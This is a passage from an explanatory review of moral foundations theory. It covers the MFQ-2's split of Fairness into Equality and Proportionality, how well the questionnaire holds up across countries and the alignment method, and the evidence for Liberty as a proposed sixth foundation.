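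The differences between countries are harder to interpret. The researchers report that equality and proportionality are more independent in WEIRD countries, but their estimate of that trend is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, so there may be no trend. A trend could also appear if people in some countries are more inclined to give high answers to every question. That habit would raise all the correlations, so it does not undermine the conclusion that the two scales measure different things.

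The best argument for separating Equality from Proportionality is that they predict opposite political leanings. The researchers used all six foundation scores together to predict people's positions on a ten-point scale from left to right. With the other five scores held constant, an extra point of Equality went with a position 0.57 points further left, and an extra point of Proportionality with one 0.30 points further right. Ben (Equality 5, Proportionality 1) and Ana (Equality 1, Proportionality 5) have the same averaged Fairness score, but Ben's predicted position is about 3.5 points to the left of Ana's (4 × 0.57 + 4 × 0.30 = 3.48).

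The relationship with ideology is also curved. Equality scores are higher towards both political extremes, and Atari and colleagues describe the curve for Proportionality as the same shape upside down. The equations give a slightly different picture. If c is a person's distance to the right of the middle of the scale, the fitted curves are roughly

Equality = constant − 0.06c + 0.02c²

Proportionality = constant + 0.05c − 0.006c²

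The first curve is lowest at c = 0.06 / (2 × 0.02) = 1.5, a little right of centre, and rises on both sides, ending much higher on the far left than on the far right. The second peaks at c = 0.05 / (2 × 0.006), or about 4.2, nearly at the right-hand end of the scale, so Proportionality mostly rises from left to right and levels off. Both calculations assume that the researchers measured ideology from the middle of the scale, as is usual. The curves are shallow, and pooling 19 countries with different ideas of left and right could create some of the bend.

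The new Equality and Proportionality scores overlap only modestly with the old Fairness score. In a further study of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, MFQ-1 Fairness correlated at 0.33 with Equality and at 0.20 with Proportionality. Atari and colleagues conclude that the old scale captured both, but the two new scores together account for only about 15% of the variation in the old one. Part of the reason is noise in the answers, since the MFQ-1 Fairness scale is not very reliable. Even so, old Fairness correlated more strongly with the new Care score (0.45) than with Equality or Proportionality, and Proportionality correlated more strongly with old Authority (0.31) than with old Fairness. The new questionnaire seems to leave out much of what the MFQ-1 measured as Fairness, including concern about rights and equal treatment. Researchers therefore cannot convert an old Fairness score into the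 two new ones.

### Do both meet the criteria?

Atari and colleagues argue that Equality and Proportionality each satisfy the five criteria for a foundation. Their argument is one paragraph long, relies mostly on citations to other work, and is stronger in some parts than in others.

They cite research in which people reacted quickly and emotionally to violations of both principles. They also have reasonable evidence that both principles are culturally widespread, from the 19 countries they studied and from ethnographic studies. However, their participants were all educated enough to fill in an online survey, and none came from the small-scale societies to which the theory's proponents gave special weight in 2013.

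The evidence on condemnation by third parties is less clear. To show that Equality is common in such judgments, they note that people care about how their own payoff compares with others'. But that is a concern about oneself, unlike the reaction of a neighbour who hears about the garden and thinks Ben got too much. Their other evidence fits better because it concerns people who divide resources among groups, using one principle or the other as a rule of thumb.

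As evidence of innate preparedness, they say that both concerns appear in young children and, to some extent, in other primates. But the primate evidence does not support a split. Sarah Brosnan, the primatologist they cite, found it difficult to tell the two principles apart in animals, as Goudarzi and colleagues point out. There is some evidence that capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques take effort into account when they react to rewards, which would favour Proportionality. Few researchers have designed experiments that would reveal a separate concern for equality, so its absence from the animal literature is only weak evidence that animals lack it.

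On evolution, they state that both principles are stable strategies for cooperation, citing Rai and Fiske. They do not set out a separate model for each or explain why natural selection would have produced two mechanisms instead of one flexible one. Despite this gap, Equality and Proportionality have at least as good a claim to being foundations as Authority and Purity had in 2013.

Skurka was more cautious about similar results. In the press release, he was unsure whether Equity and Proportionality are foundations or "simply values that shape how we view the world around us", and he wanted evidence from outside the United States. The 19-country data provide some evidence that people in many places hold distinguishable views about equality and merit, but they do not show where those views come from.

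### What the Equality items ask about

Atari and colleagues define Equality as "intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals". All six items that measure it are about how money, rewards or resources are distributed. The table lists paraphrases of the items with their loadings on the Equality factor.

| Item | Loading |
|---|---|
| The world would be better if everyone earned the same | 0.88 |
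| Society would have fewer problems if incomes were the same | 0.86 |
| Ideally, everyone would end up with about the same amount of money | 0.81 |
| Everyone should get the same quantity of resources in life | 0.54 |
| It upsets me when some people in my country have much more money than others | 0.52 |
| People who work towards a common goal should share the rewards equally, even if some worked harder | 0.38 |

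None of the six MFQ-2 equality items is about equal treatment. A person who believes that everyone should have one vote, that the law should treat rich and poor alike and that children should take turns on the swing could still answer 1, the lowest score, to all six. This omission matters because people apply different principles in different parts of life. Goudarzi and colleagues cite interviews by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who found that Americans tend to favour reward by merit in economic matters but equality in private life and in politics. The MFQ-2 items cover equality only in economic matters, where Americans favour it least.

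The Equality items are also hard to agree with, since several describe a world in which everyone has the same income. Someone who thinks that chief executives earn far too much, but that a surgeon should earn more than a cashier, will disagree with most of them. In all 19 countries the average Equality score was lower than the average Proportionality score. But the Proportionality items are much easier to accept, since most people can agree that effort should affect the size of a pay rise. The difference in scores therefore does not show that people everywhere care more about merit.

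The item closest to the case of Ana and Ben has the lowest loading. How people would divide the reward for shared work is only loosely related to whether they want everyone in society to have the same income. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes would expect this, since they regard fairness between individuals and equality across a group as separate concerns. The low loading fits less well with the official definition, which is about individuals.

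### Where need belongs

The new scheme leaves out need, the principle of giving most to those who need it most. The psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished need from equity and equality in 1975. If Ben has three children and Ana lives alone, need might justify giving Ben 65 of the 100. He would get 50 under Equality and 30 under Proportionality.

Graham, Iyer and Meindl defend leaving need out. They note that several research groups have found scores for need and equality so close that separating them has little practical use. Some theorists go further and treat need as a kind of equality, in which the aim is to meet everyone's needs to the same degree rather than give everyone the same amount.

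That is a fair reason not to add a seventh scale, but it does not show that the MFQ-2 covers need. The Equality items are about everyone having the same amount. Someone who believes that a disabled person should receive more than a healthy one has good reason to reject them, and would then be recorded as caring little about Equality. The Care items might capture some of this concern, since one is about the pain of seeing someone ignore another person's needs, but none is about how to divide anything. Rai and Fiske place need under Unity, with the obligations of families and close groups. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, hunters often receive only a small part of their own kill, and families who cannot hunt still get food. Leaving out need is a serious omission in a theory meant to cover all cultures, because such a society follows neither Equality nor Proportionality very closely.

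### A moral intuition or an economic attitude?

The wording of the items suggests that the Equality scale may measure an opinion about economic policy. Two of its three strongest items are not moral statements. "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" is a prediction, and a person could accept it while thinking equal incomes unjust. Only one of the scale's six items describes an emotional reaction, although the theory is about quick, emotional intuitions.

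Correlations with other questionnaires strengthen the suspicion. In the study of 1,410 people, Equality correlated at 0.56 with support for redistributing income and at 0.58 with left-wing authoritarianism, a hostile and coercive form of opposition to established hierarchies. It correlated at only 0.29 with valuing social justice and equality as guiding principles, while Care correlated with the same measure at 0.51. Equality was also uncorrelated with empathic concern (−0.01), even though Graham, Iyer and Meindl had written that support for equality comes from care for other people's well-being.

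Equality also correlated at 0.42 with a preference for merit, not far below the 0.50 for Proportionality. A person can consistently hold both views. For example, one item in the merit scale says that qualifications should count for more than seniority in promotions, which is compatible with wanting everyone's pay to be equal. The merit scale may also be a poor test. Loyalty, which has no obvious connection with merit, correlated with it at 0.50 too, so some participants may just have agreed with most of what they read. On average, about 235 people completed each set of questionnaires in this study, so its individual correlations deserve only modest trust.

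Proportionality may also reflect an economic ideology. Using data from more than 160 countries between 1995 and 2019, Goudarzi and colleagues argue that free-market economic systems lead people to believe in reward by merit. Most of the Proportionality items are about work and its rewards, so on this account the MFQ-2's Equality and Proportionality scales would measure rival economic ideologies, each the product of particular institutions.

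Defenders of the split can reasonably reply that the theory expects innate intuitions to attach to current triggers, and that money is the most familiar thing people share out in modern societies. If a dislike of unequal shares is innate, it should show up in opinions about income and predict support for redistribution. Influence from institutions is also consistent with the theory, which gives culture a large role. Equality also measures more than left-wing economic attitudes. Across the 19 countries, more religious people scored somewhat higher on Equality after the researchers controlled for the other five scores, but they would probably have scored lower if it measured only those attitudes.

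This answer shows only that the results are compatible with an underlying moral intuition. An ordinary political opinion could produce nearly all of the same correlations. There is strong evidence that people distinguish equality from merit, and a single Fairness score hides this important difference. The evidence that the MFQ-2 Equality score measures a foundation is much weaker, and for now "support for economic equality" would be a more accurate name for it. Researchers could add items about taking turns, equal votes and equal treatment by officials, and see whether the answers group with those about income. They could also show people cases like Ana and Ben's, in which the respondent has nothing to gain, and record their immediate reactions. If the people who immediately dislike the 70–30 split also object to unequal votes and unequal incomes, the evidence that Equality is a foundation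 will be much stronger.

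## The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire and how well it works across countries

The Equality and Proportionality scales belong to the MFQ-2, which Atari and colleagues wrote from scratch to replace the MFQ-1. This time the team collected data from at least two countries at every stage. The MFQ-2 is a much better instrument, and its six scales are fairly reliable in all 19 countries where the team tested the final version. But comparing average scores between countries is still risky, and the team advises caution with Purity.

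### From 116 statements to 36

The authors met seven times to agree on an initial list of 116 statements. They dropped the MFQ-1's relevance questions, which had lowered the reliability of its scales and confused some researchers, who used only that half of the questionnaire. Every item is now a statement that people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Because the theory is about quick intuitions, the authors included many statements about emotions, such as feeling good when cheaters get caught.

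They then shortened the list in four steps.

| Items tested | Date | Countries (participants) | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | August 2020 | United States (494), India (346) | 90 |
| 90 | September 2020 | United States (491), India (380), Iran (100) | 71 |
| 71 | January 2021 | United States (515), Ecuador (517), China (517) | 49, plus one new item |
| 50 | May 2021 | 19 new countries (3,902) | 36 |

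The team added Iran because the MFQ-1 had worked especially badly there, and because Iran is culturally about as far from the United States as from China. They wanted 200 Iranians but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented them from paying participants. For the third step, they chose three countries that were as different from one another as possible. During this process, they removed items that almost everyone accepted or rejected, items with weak loadings, and items that repeated others.

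These are normal rules for building a questionnaire, but they changed what this one measures. The full list of 116 items, which Atari and colleagues give in their supplement, includes several about equal treatment, such as "I believe everyone should have equal opportunities in life". Americans and Indians both averaged about 4.3 out of 5 on that item, so it revealed little about how people differ, and the team dropped it after the second step. The first cut had already removed an item about parents who favour one child, along with four items about giving more to those in need, which the team had filed under Proportionality. The Equality items that remain are the ones people disagree about, and most concern equal incomes. This is awkward for a theory of shared foundations, because the rules can remove items that everybody endorses, and those may be excellent evidence of a foundation.

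The first cut also removed every item that a person with a strong moral concern should disagree with, such as "I believe there is nothing sacred about human body", and the final questionnaire has none. People misread such items, but researchers can use them to detect participants who agree with everything.

### How well the six scales hold together

For the 19-country study, a commercial survey company recruited about 205 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and political orientation. In the pooled data, a model with six factors had a CFI of 0.979, above the conventional threshold of 0.95. That model is lenient because it lets every item load on all six factors. When Atari and colleagues tied each item only to its own foundation and fitted the model in all the countries at once, the CFI was 0.896. They describe this as a good fit, although they had criticized the MFQ-1 for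 missing conventional thresholds.

The results for single countries are weaker. With the stricter model, Atari and colleagues report CFIs from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of about 0.86. Even after they let the errors of 21 pairs of items correlate, the highest CFI for any country was only 0.92. The root mean square error of approximation, another common measure of fit, was more favourable, at 0.06 or 0.07 in every country (lower is better, and many researchers accept values below 0.08). The model did at least run in all 19 countries, whereas the short form of the MFQ-1 had failed in all nine countries of Iurino and Saucier's first set.

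Seven of the 36 items have loadings below 0.3 on their intended factor, and four of those load more strongly on Authority. The items with the highest loadings suggest that the Loyalty scale mostly measures patriotism and the Purity scale mostly measures sexual restraint. The three strongest Loyalty items (0.70 to 0.83) are about one's country, while an item about loyalty within a sports team loads at only 0.10. None of the six Loyalty items mentions the family, which is the most important group in much of the world. The two strongest Purity items are about chastity (0.84) and virginity before marriage (0.79), while treating the body as a temple loads at 0.21 and preferring natural medicines at 0.25.

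Reliability is the questionnaire's clearest success. Atari and colleagues report it as omega, which is similar to Cronbach's alpha but does not assume that all items are equally good. The averages across countries are 0.90 for Care, 0.89 for Equality and Loyalty, 0.86 for Authority, 0.83 for Proportionality and 0.82 for Purity. Alpha is somewhat lower, and for Purity it falls below 0.70 in seven countries, including Japan, Egypt and France. The only other alpha below 0.70 is for Proportionality in Belgium. None of the MFQ-1's five scales had exceeded 0.70 in Pakistan.

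### The alignment method

Researchers normally need equal intercepts to compare averages, but with 19 countries some intercepts will always differ. Atari and colleagues therefore used alignment, a method that the statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014. It compares countries without requiring equal intercepts and loadings, by searching for the country averages that would leave most of them nearly equal and only a few very different.

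A variation on the earlier example with four Purity items shows how this works. Suppose that people in country A average 2.8 on every item. People in country B average 2.8 on three items and 4.0 on the fourth. There are at least two possible explanations:

- People in both countries care equally about purity, and the fourth item's intercept is 1.2 points too high in country B.
- People in country B care more, enough to raise every answer by 0.3 points. In that case, three intercepts are 0.3 too low and the fourth is 0.9 too high.

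Alignment penalizes each discrepancy by roughly its square root, so several medium discrepancies cost more than one large one:

first explanation: √1.2 ≈ 1.10

second explanation: 3 × √0.3 + √0.9 ≈ 2.59

The method selects the first explanation and estimates no difference between the two countries. A plain average of the four items would have put country B 0.3 points ahead.

Alignment works only if most items behave the same way in every country. If two of the four items were 1.2 points too high in country B, the penalty would be 2 × √1.2 ≈ 2.19 both for a model in which the countries are equal and for one in which people in country B care far more and the other two items are too low. Like the stricter tests of invariance, alignment also cannot detect a bias that raises the answers to every item equally.

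Each MFQ-2 scale has 114 intercepts, one for each of its six items in each of 19 countries. By a common rule of thumb, up to 25% of them can differ before comparisons of averages become unreliable.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

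Five scales pass, though one more deviant intercept would have put Loyalty over the limit. Purity clearly fails, and the item about the body as a temple contributes most to the failure. The loadings hardly differ across countries, so researchers can be fairly confident when they compare how the scores relate to other variables, such as religion or politics. Comparisons of average scores have the most support for Care and Proportionality, much less for Equality and Loyalty, and very little for Purity.

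A few bad items have only a limited effect on the adjusted averages that alignment produces. However, the country averages that Atari and colleagues publish are on the original scale from 1 to 5 and appear to be plain averages of people's answers, so any faulty intercepts affect them fully.

### Do Egyptians care more about everything?

These are the published averages for four of the 19 countries, with a last column that averages the six scores.

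| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 4.18 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.33 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.73 |

Of the 19 countries, Egypt has the highest score on every foundation except Authority, and Japan has the lowest on every foundation except Purity. It seems more likely that Japanese participants were reluctant to choose the top of the scale than that they care less than people in every other country about suffering, equality, merit, loyalty and authority.

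Subtracting each country's overall average is a rough way to remove such habits. Egypt's average is 1.45 points higher than Japan's, so the subtraction shrinks Egypt's lead from 1.76 to 0.31 on Loyalty and from 1.56 to 0.11 on Purity. On Care, Japan moves slightly ahead. General differences in how people answer could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two countries. They explain less of the gap between Egypt and Ireland, where about 0.8 of the 1.68-point difference on Purity remains.

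The subtraction goes too far if Egyptians really do have stronger moral feelings of every kind. The final questionnaire cannot show whether they do, since anyone who tends to agree with statements scores high on everything. But the discarded items offer some evidence. In the first step of the construction, Atari and colleagues found that Indian participants agreed more than Americans both that everyone should love their own country (4.30 against 2.87) and that they wished the world had no nations or borders (3.77 against 2.62). They also agreed more both that the body houses something sacred and that nothing about it is sacred. The simplest explanation is that they were readier to agree with statements in general.

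The team's main conclusion about culture rests on an index of each country's cultural distance from the United States, which covers 14 of the 19 countries. People in more distant countries scored higher on all six foundations. Five of the correlations are small, between 0.15 and 0.25, and a general readiness to agree could produce all of them. The strongest evidence of a cultural difference is the correlation of 0.43 for Purity, the one scale whose averages failed the test of comparability. Muslim participants also scored higher than Christians and non-religious people on all six scales, which is open to the same doubt.

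### Individualizing and binding outside the United States

Atari and colleagues drew a network for each country to check whether the individualizing and binding groups appear outside the United States. Each point is a foundation, and the line between two points represents the correlation between those foundations after controlling for the others. They then used an algorithm to look for clusters of closely connected points.

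In American data, the MFQ-1 answers of 262,629 people from YourMorals.org form the two expected clusters, which are almost completely separate. Care and Fairness (the "individualizing" foundations) are in one, and Loyalty, Authority and Purity (the "binding" foundations) are in the other. The MFQ-2 answers of 515 Americans also formed two clusters, but of the two halves of Fairness, only Equality stayed with Care, while Proportionality joined the binding foundations. Proportionality is about what an individual deserves, so "individualizing" and "binding" no longer describe the two clusters very well.

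In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters as the United States, and in Peru, Equality and Purity formed a cluster apart from the rest. The team at one point counts four countries with two clusters, but these three and the other 16 make up all 19, and no fourth appears in their supplement. A later Turkish study repeated the mistake, describing 16 samples out of 20.

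Atari and colleagues suggest that the complete separation of the two groups is a WEIRD phenomenon, but that is too broad, since France, Belgium and Switzerland each had a single cluster too. The two countries that match the American pattern are rich and English-speaking. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* illustrates the finding by contrasting the United States with Morocco, but a contrast with France would have illustrated it equally well.

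The single clusters may also be partly an artefact. If people in a country tend to agree with everything, all six scores rise together and the clusters merge. A sample of 205 may be too small to reveal a modest division. Even so, researchers should check that the foundations form individualizing and binding groups in a new country before reporting scores for those groups.

Authority had the strongest connections to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries. Overlapping questions probably explain some of this, because several items written for Loyalty, Purity and Proportionality load more strongly on Authority than on their own factor. Respect for tradition and leadership may also be central to many moral codes.

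### What the new questionnaire predicts

In their study of 1,410 people, Atari and colleagues also compared how well the two questionnaires predict traits and attitudes such as empathy, religiosity and authoritarianism. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variation on average and the MFQ-1 explained 30%. The MFQ-2 still did better when the team left out Proportionality, so its advantage does not depend on having an extra score. The team had also predicted 18 specific correlations and found 17 of them. For the other, they expected people with higher left-wing authoritarianism to score lower on Authority, but the two were unrelated.

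This is good evidence that the MFQ-2 works better for Americans, who made up 82% of the sample. The others came from India and Canada, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well it works in Egypt or Peru. The outcomes were answers to other questionnaires, and people who readily agree with one set of statements may readily agree with the next. The theory gives no reason to expect people who value chastity to enjoy manipulating others, so this tendency to agree may explain why Purity correlated at 0.43 with a measure of psychopathy that includes the statement "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings."

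### Who answered, and in which language

Besides small-scale societies and people with little schooling, the 19-country survey left out most of Asia. It did not include India or China, the two most populous countries, although input from both helped shape the items. Japan was the only country from East, South or Southeast Asia. Despite the quotas, not every sample was representative of its country. The Egyptian participants averaged 44.8 years old and the Belgians 45.1, although Egypt's population is much younger than Belgium's.

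Atari and colleagues had the questionnaire translated into local languages, but Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans answered in English, and Belgians and Swiss only in French. The team mentions seven languages but describes surveys in eight. They also list Spanish as the language of the Moroccan survey, which is probably a mistake, since most Moroccans speak Arabic or Berber.

### Tests by other researchers

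Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States in 2023. Their results supported the six foundations, but they found, as they had with the MFQ-1, that Loyalty works better as two factors, one for the country and one for smaller groups. The loadings in the 19-country study also suggest this split, since the statements about the country are much more closely related to each other than the others are.

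Three papers from 2026 tested the questionnaire in other European countries. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptable fit for the six factors in three Polish studies with 765 people. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability in four Spanish studies, two of which related the scores to negative attitudes towards migrants and people with obesity. *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) examines how the scores relate to ideology, religiosity and personality. These studies help researchers in the three countries, but tests outside Europe and North America reveal more about cultural bias.

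In Turkey, researchers analysed answers from a sample of 1,099 people that matched the population in age and gender. They had recruited 1,892 people but excluded 675 for incomplete answers and 118 for unusual response patterns, and these exclusions may have made the results look better than they were. The six-factor model fitted very well (CFI 0.990), again in the lenient version that lets items load on several factors. Five items still loaded most strongly on the wrong foundation, three of them from Authority. The individualizing and binding factors were almost impossible to tell apart, so the researchers chose a single overall factor. Neither Equality nor Proportionality correlated with left-right position in Turkey, although they predicted opposite political leanings in the pooled 19-country data.

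The Turkish team also compared the MFQ-2 with a questionnaire based on a rival theory, Morality-as-Cooperation. The anthropologist Oliver Curry and his colleagues hold that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They list seven moral domains (family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property) and leave out Care and Purity. The MFQ-2 explained an average of 12% of the variation across eight outcomes, while the rival questionnaire explained 5%.

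The ranking reversed when the researchers measured behaviour. Participants played two games, knowing that a lottery would select a few of them to play for real money. In the public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and share out equally. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The total score on the cooperation questionnaire correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the pot and at 0.15 with giving. The total MFQ-2 score correlated at 0.06 with contributions and had no significant correlation with giving, although Care alone was weakly related to both.

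This result casts doubt on using MFQ-2 scores to predict behaviour, but it is not decisive evidence for the rival theory. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in contributions. The two questionnaires also used different formats, with the cooperation questionnaire asking about relevance on a scale from 0 to 100. The games tested cooperation and generosity, which favours the rival theory. There is no obvious reason why concern for chastity or respect for elders should make people share money with strangers. A fairer test would include behaviour that involves obedience, group loyalty or disgust.

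The evidence from Ghana is less encouraging. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalyses the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at one university, who completed the MFQ-2 on paper and in English. The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.980, but the estimation method tends to give higher values than the one used for the single-country figures above. Purity had an alpha of only 0.58. It correlated at 0.19 with religiosity, compared with 0.72 in the mostly American sample. The correlation may be low partly because the trainees rated their religiosity at 8.1 out of 10 on average, which leaves little variation for any questionnaire to explain.

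The individualizing and binding factors correlated at 0.97 in Ghana, so they were practically the same. Care grouped with the four binding foundations, leaving Equality separate. The usual individualizing score, which combines Care and Equality, had an alpha of 0.40, far too low for a score meant to measure one thing.

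## Liberty as a proposed foundation

Haidt included Liberty in his list of foundations in 2012, but it is still only a candidate, and neither the MFQ-1 nor the MFQ-2 has a score for it.

According to this proposal, people are born ready to resent anyone who dominates others and restricts their freedom. Psychologists use the term reactance for a closely related feeling, in which people want to do something even more because someone in charge has forbidden it. Liberty is in tension with Authority. Insulting a fair teacher violates Authority, for example, while a teacher who humiliates pupils for fun violates Liberty. Haidt thinks people accept some leaders as legitimate but watch for signs that they are becoming tyrants.

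### The evolutionary story

Haidt makes his case in *The Righteous Mind*, and the blog post *138. Righteous Mind* (2016) reproduces much of it. He starts with the puzzle of why nomadic hunter-gatherers have no chiefs when humans seem to have inherited a readiness for hierarchy from their primate ancestors. In these groups nobody is in charge, at least among the adult men, and norms encourage sharing meat.

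His solution comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In the earliest human groups, as among chimpanzees, a dominant male and an ally or two bullied the rest. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on such a male and kill him. About 500,000 years ago, people began making better weapons, and once everyone had a spear, the strongest man could no longer count on winning every fight. Language then let the others gossip about a bully and agree on what to do. They could shame him, drive him out or, if necessary, kill him. Boehm calls the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which ordinary members of the group unite against anyone who tries to rule them.

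In this account, people still wanted power, and men tried to dominate others when they could get away with it, but those who went too far were less likely to survive and have children. Haidt proposes that the Liberty foundation evolved in response to attempts at domination, and that signs of such attempts were its original triggers.

Haidt argues that the triggers of this anger today depend on politics, with American liberals directing it at those who oppress the weak, and sometimes at the very rich, and conservatives directing it at taxes, regulations and the United Nations.

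### The search for a sixth foundation

In 2008 Haidt published an essay on why Americans vote Republican, and many readers sent him angry emails, often about what hard workers deserve. The emails made him wonder whether anger at oppressors differs from anger at cheats, and research on egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers persuaded him that it does. He and his colleagues also challenged the public to criticize the theory and suggest new foundations. They received strong arguments for liberty, and went on to investigate honesty, ownership and waste as further candidates.

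Libertarians, who want as little government as possible in both business and private life, had particular reason to complain about the theory. "We do poorly by libertarians," Haidt admitted on Econlib in March 2010, and he expected to publish a revision later that year. In *Morality and Political Psychology*, a guest post for Scientific American, his colleague Ravi Iyer mentioned a competition to find the sixth foundation. Iyer wrote that the team was "certain to add" liberty, given the rise of the Tea Party, a movement against high taxes and big government that began in 2009, and how much Americans were talking about liberty. By 2012 Haidt was more cautious, calling the new foundation provisional because the team had not yet tested it as rigorously as the other five.

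### What libertarians value

The main evidence comes from *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012), which used data from 157,804 visitors to YourMorals.org who had grown up in the United States. When they registered, they could call themselves libertarian instead of choosing a point between liberal and conservative, and 11,994 did. The researchers compared them with 97,021 liberals and 21,278 conservatives. The libertarians were 80% male and mostly white and, like all the site's visitors, were self-selected.

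Visitors chose which surveys to take, and 8,539 of the libertarians took the MFQ-1. Only 525 of them answered the eleven new questions about liberty, along with about 3,200 other people. The answers formed two factors, which correlated at only 0.27. Six items were about economic liberty, meaning freedom from government interference and the right to enjoy one's wealth (alpha = 0.81). Three were about lifestyle liberty, such as the freedom to decide which traditions to follow (alpha = 0.60).

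These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |

In the first five rows, libertarians appear to have few moral concerns. They score about as low as liberals on Loyalty, Authority and Purity, about as low as conservatives on Fairness, and lower than both on Care. But they score highest on both kinds of liberty. Haidt points out in *The Largest Study Ever of Libertarian Psychology* that this pattern does not fit anywhere on a line from left to right.

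The researchers express the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On lifestyle liberty, libertarians scored 0.81 above liberals and 1.19 above conservatives, both large differences. On economic liberty, libertarians scored 0.52 above conservatives and 2.56 above liberals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 2.56 means more than 99% of libertarians score higher than the average liberal.

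That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the items, "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", is close to a definition of libertarianism. People who have just called themselves libertarians will naturally agree with it, whether or not they have an unusually strong intuition about domination.

Another problem with the economic items is that a high score is at least as much a sign of low concern for others as of love of freedom. The researchers analysed 374 people's liberty scores together with several other measures of values and found a separate factor for liberty. Economic liberty had a loading of 0.57 on this factor, but a slightly stronger loading of −0.62 on a factor for concern about other people. Lifestyle liberty fitted the liberty factor much better, with a loading of 0.76.

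Reactance, the tendency to resist restrictions and advice, provides more independent evidence. On a standard questionnaire measuring it, libertarians scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than liberals and 0.65 higher than conservatives. Iyer and colleagues suggest that people who react strongly to interference come to treat liberty as a moral principle and then find libertarianism attractive. They acknowledge that the reverse could be true, with libertarians answering the questions in line with their politics.

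Iyer and colleagues conclude that liberty is probably a moral intuition that the theory had not measured. The best support in their data may come from liberals and conservatives rather than libertarians, since both groups gave lifestyle liberty a higher average score than any of the five original foundations. The lifestyle items are easy to accept, as one of them supports freedom only when it does not infringe on the freedom of others, but it would be strange for a theory of morality to leave out something that all three groups endorse so strongly.

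### Britain and Turkey

Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, tested nine of the liberty items in Britain alongside the MFQ-1 items. They recruited 428 people, largely through social media and political forums, before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A statistical test suggested five factors, but they dropped two because they contained so few items, leaving traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Traditionalism combined items from Loyalty, Authority and Purity with one liberty item, about respect for private property, and compassion combined Care and Fairness. The liberty factor contained only liberty items, whereas none of the five original foundations had a factor to itself. Economic and lifestyle liberty, which were separate in the American data, merged into one factor. The internal consistency of the nine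 liberty items (alpha = 0.73) was within the range for the original five foundations (0.63 to 0.81).

The result was weaker in a second sample of 322 people. Harper and Rhodes had to remove several items before the three-factor model came close to fitting, with a CFI of 0.87. It still fit better than the original five factors (0.73) or those five plus Liberty (0.66). The liberty factor had only four items left, and their alpha of 0.54 was too low for a reliable score.

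The liberty scores did predict support for Britain leaving the European Union. With age, political orientation and the other scores held constant, each extra point of liberty multiplied the odds of support by 1.94 in the first sample and 2.40 in the second. This may show that a moral concern about domination influenced the vote, or equally that people who dislike government interference also disliked interference from Brussels.

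In the second sample, the nine liberty items correlated with Authority at 0.38. This is awkward for the theory because, if Liberty and Authority are in tension, people who score high on one might be expected to score low on the other. The liberty items also correlated positively with the other four foundations, so part of the explanation may be that some people agree with most statements. A person can also value both liberty and authority and feel torn between them. Still, people who score high on the liberty items do not seem unusually suspicious of authority. They may mostly be people who distrust the state, many of whom respect their parents, the army and the police.

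In *An investigation of moral foundations theory in Turkey using different measures*, Yalçındağ, Özkan and colleagues (2019) prepared Turkish versions of three instruments, including the liberty questions, and collected data from 1,432 people. They report factor structures only for the original foundations. Five factors fitted best but not well, and an analysis that did not fix the number of factors produced three, which did not match the individualizing and binding groups. Although the liberty items are available in Turkish, these results are not evidence that Turks treat liberty as a separate moral concern.

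Few researchers have followed up on the American study. In *Two Concepts of Illiberty*, a master's thesis at a Canadian university, Syed (2025) used the liberty items alongside the MFQ-2 with 155 participants. Syed treated economic and lifestyle liberty as separate political orientations and compared them with left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. The four differed on some moral concerns and overlapped on others, in ways that a single left-right scale would hide. The sample is small, and Syed designed the study to improve how political views are classified rather than to test whether Liberty is a foundation.

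### Liberty and the five criteria

Of the criteria for a foundation that Graham and colleagues set out in 2013, Liberty best meets the evolutionary one. Boehm developed his model to explain hunter-gatherer politics rather than to support Moral Foundations Theory, and it explains how people gained from restraining a bully. His account is more specific than the one Atari and colleagues offered for Equality and Proportionality.

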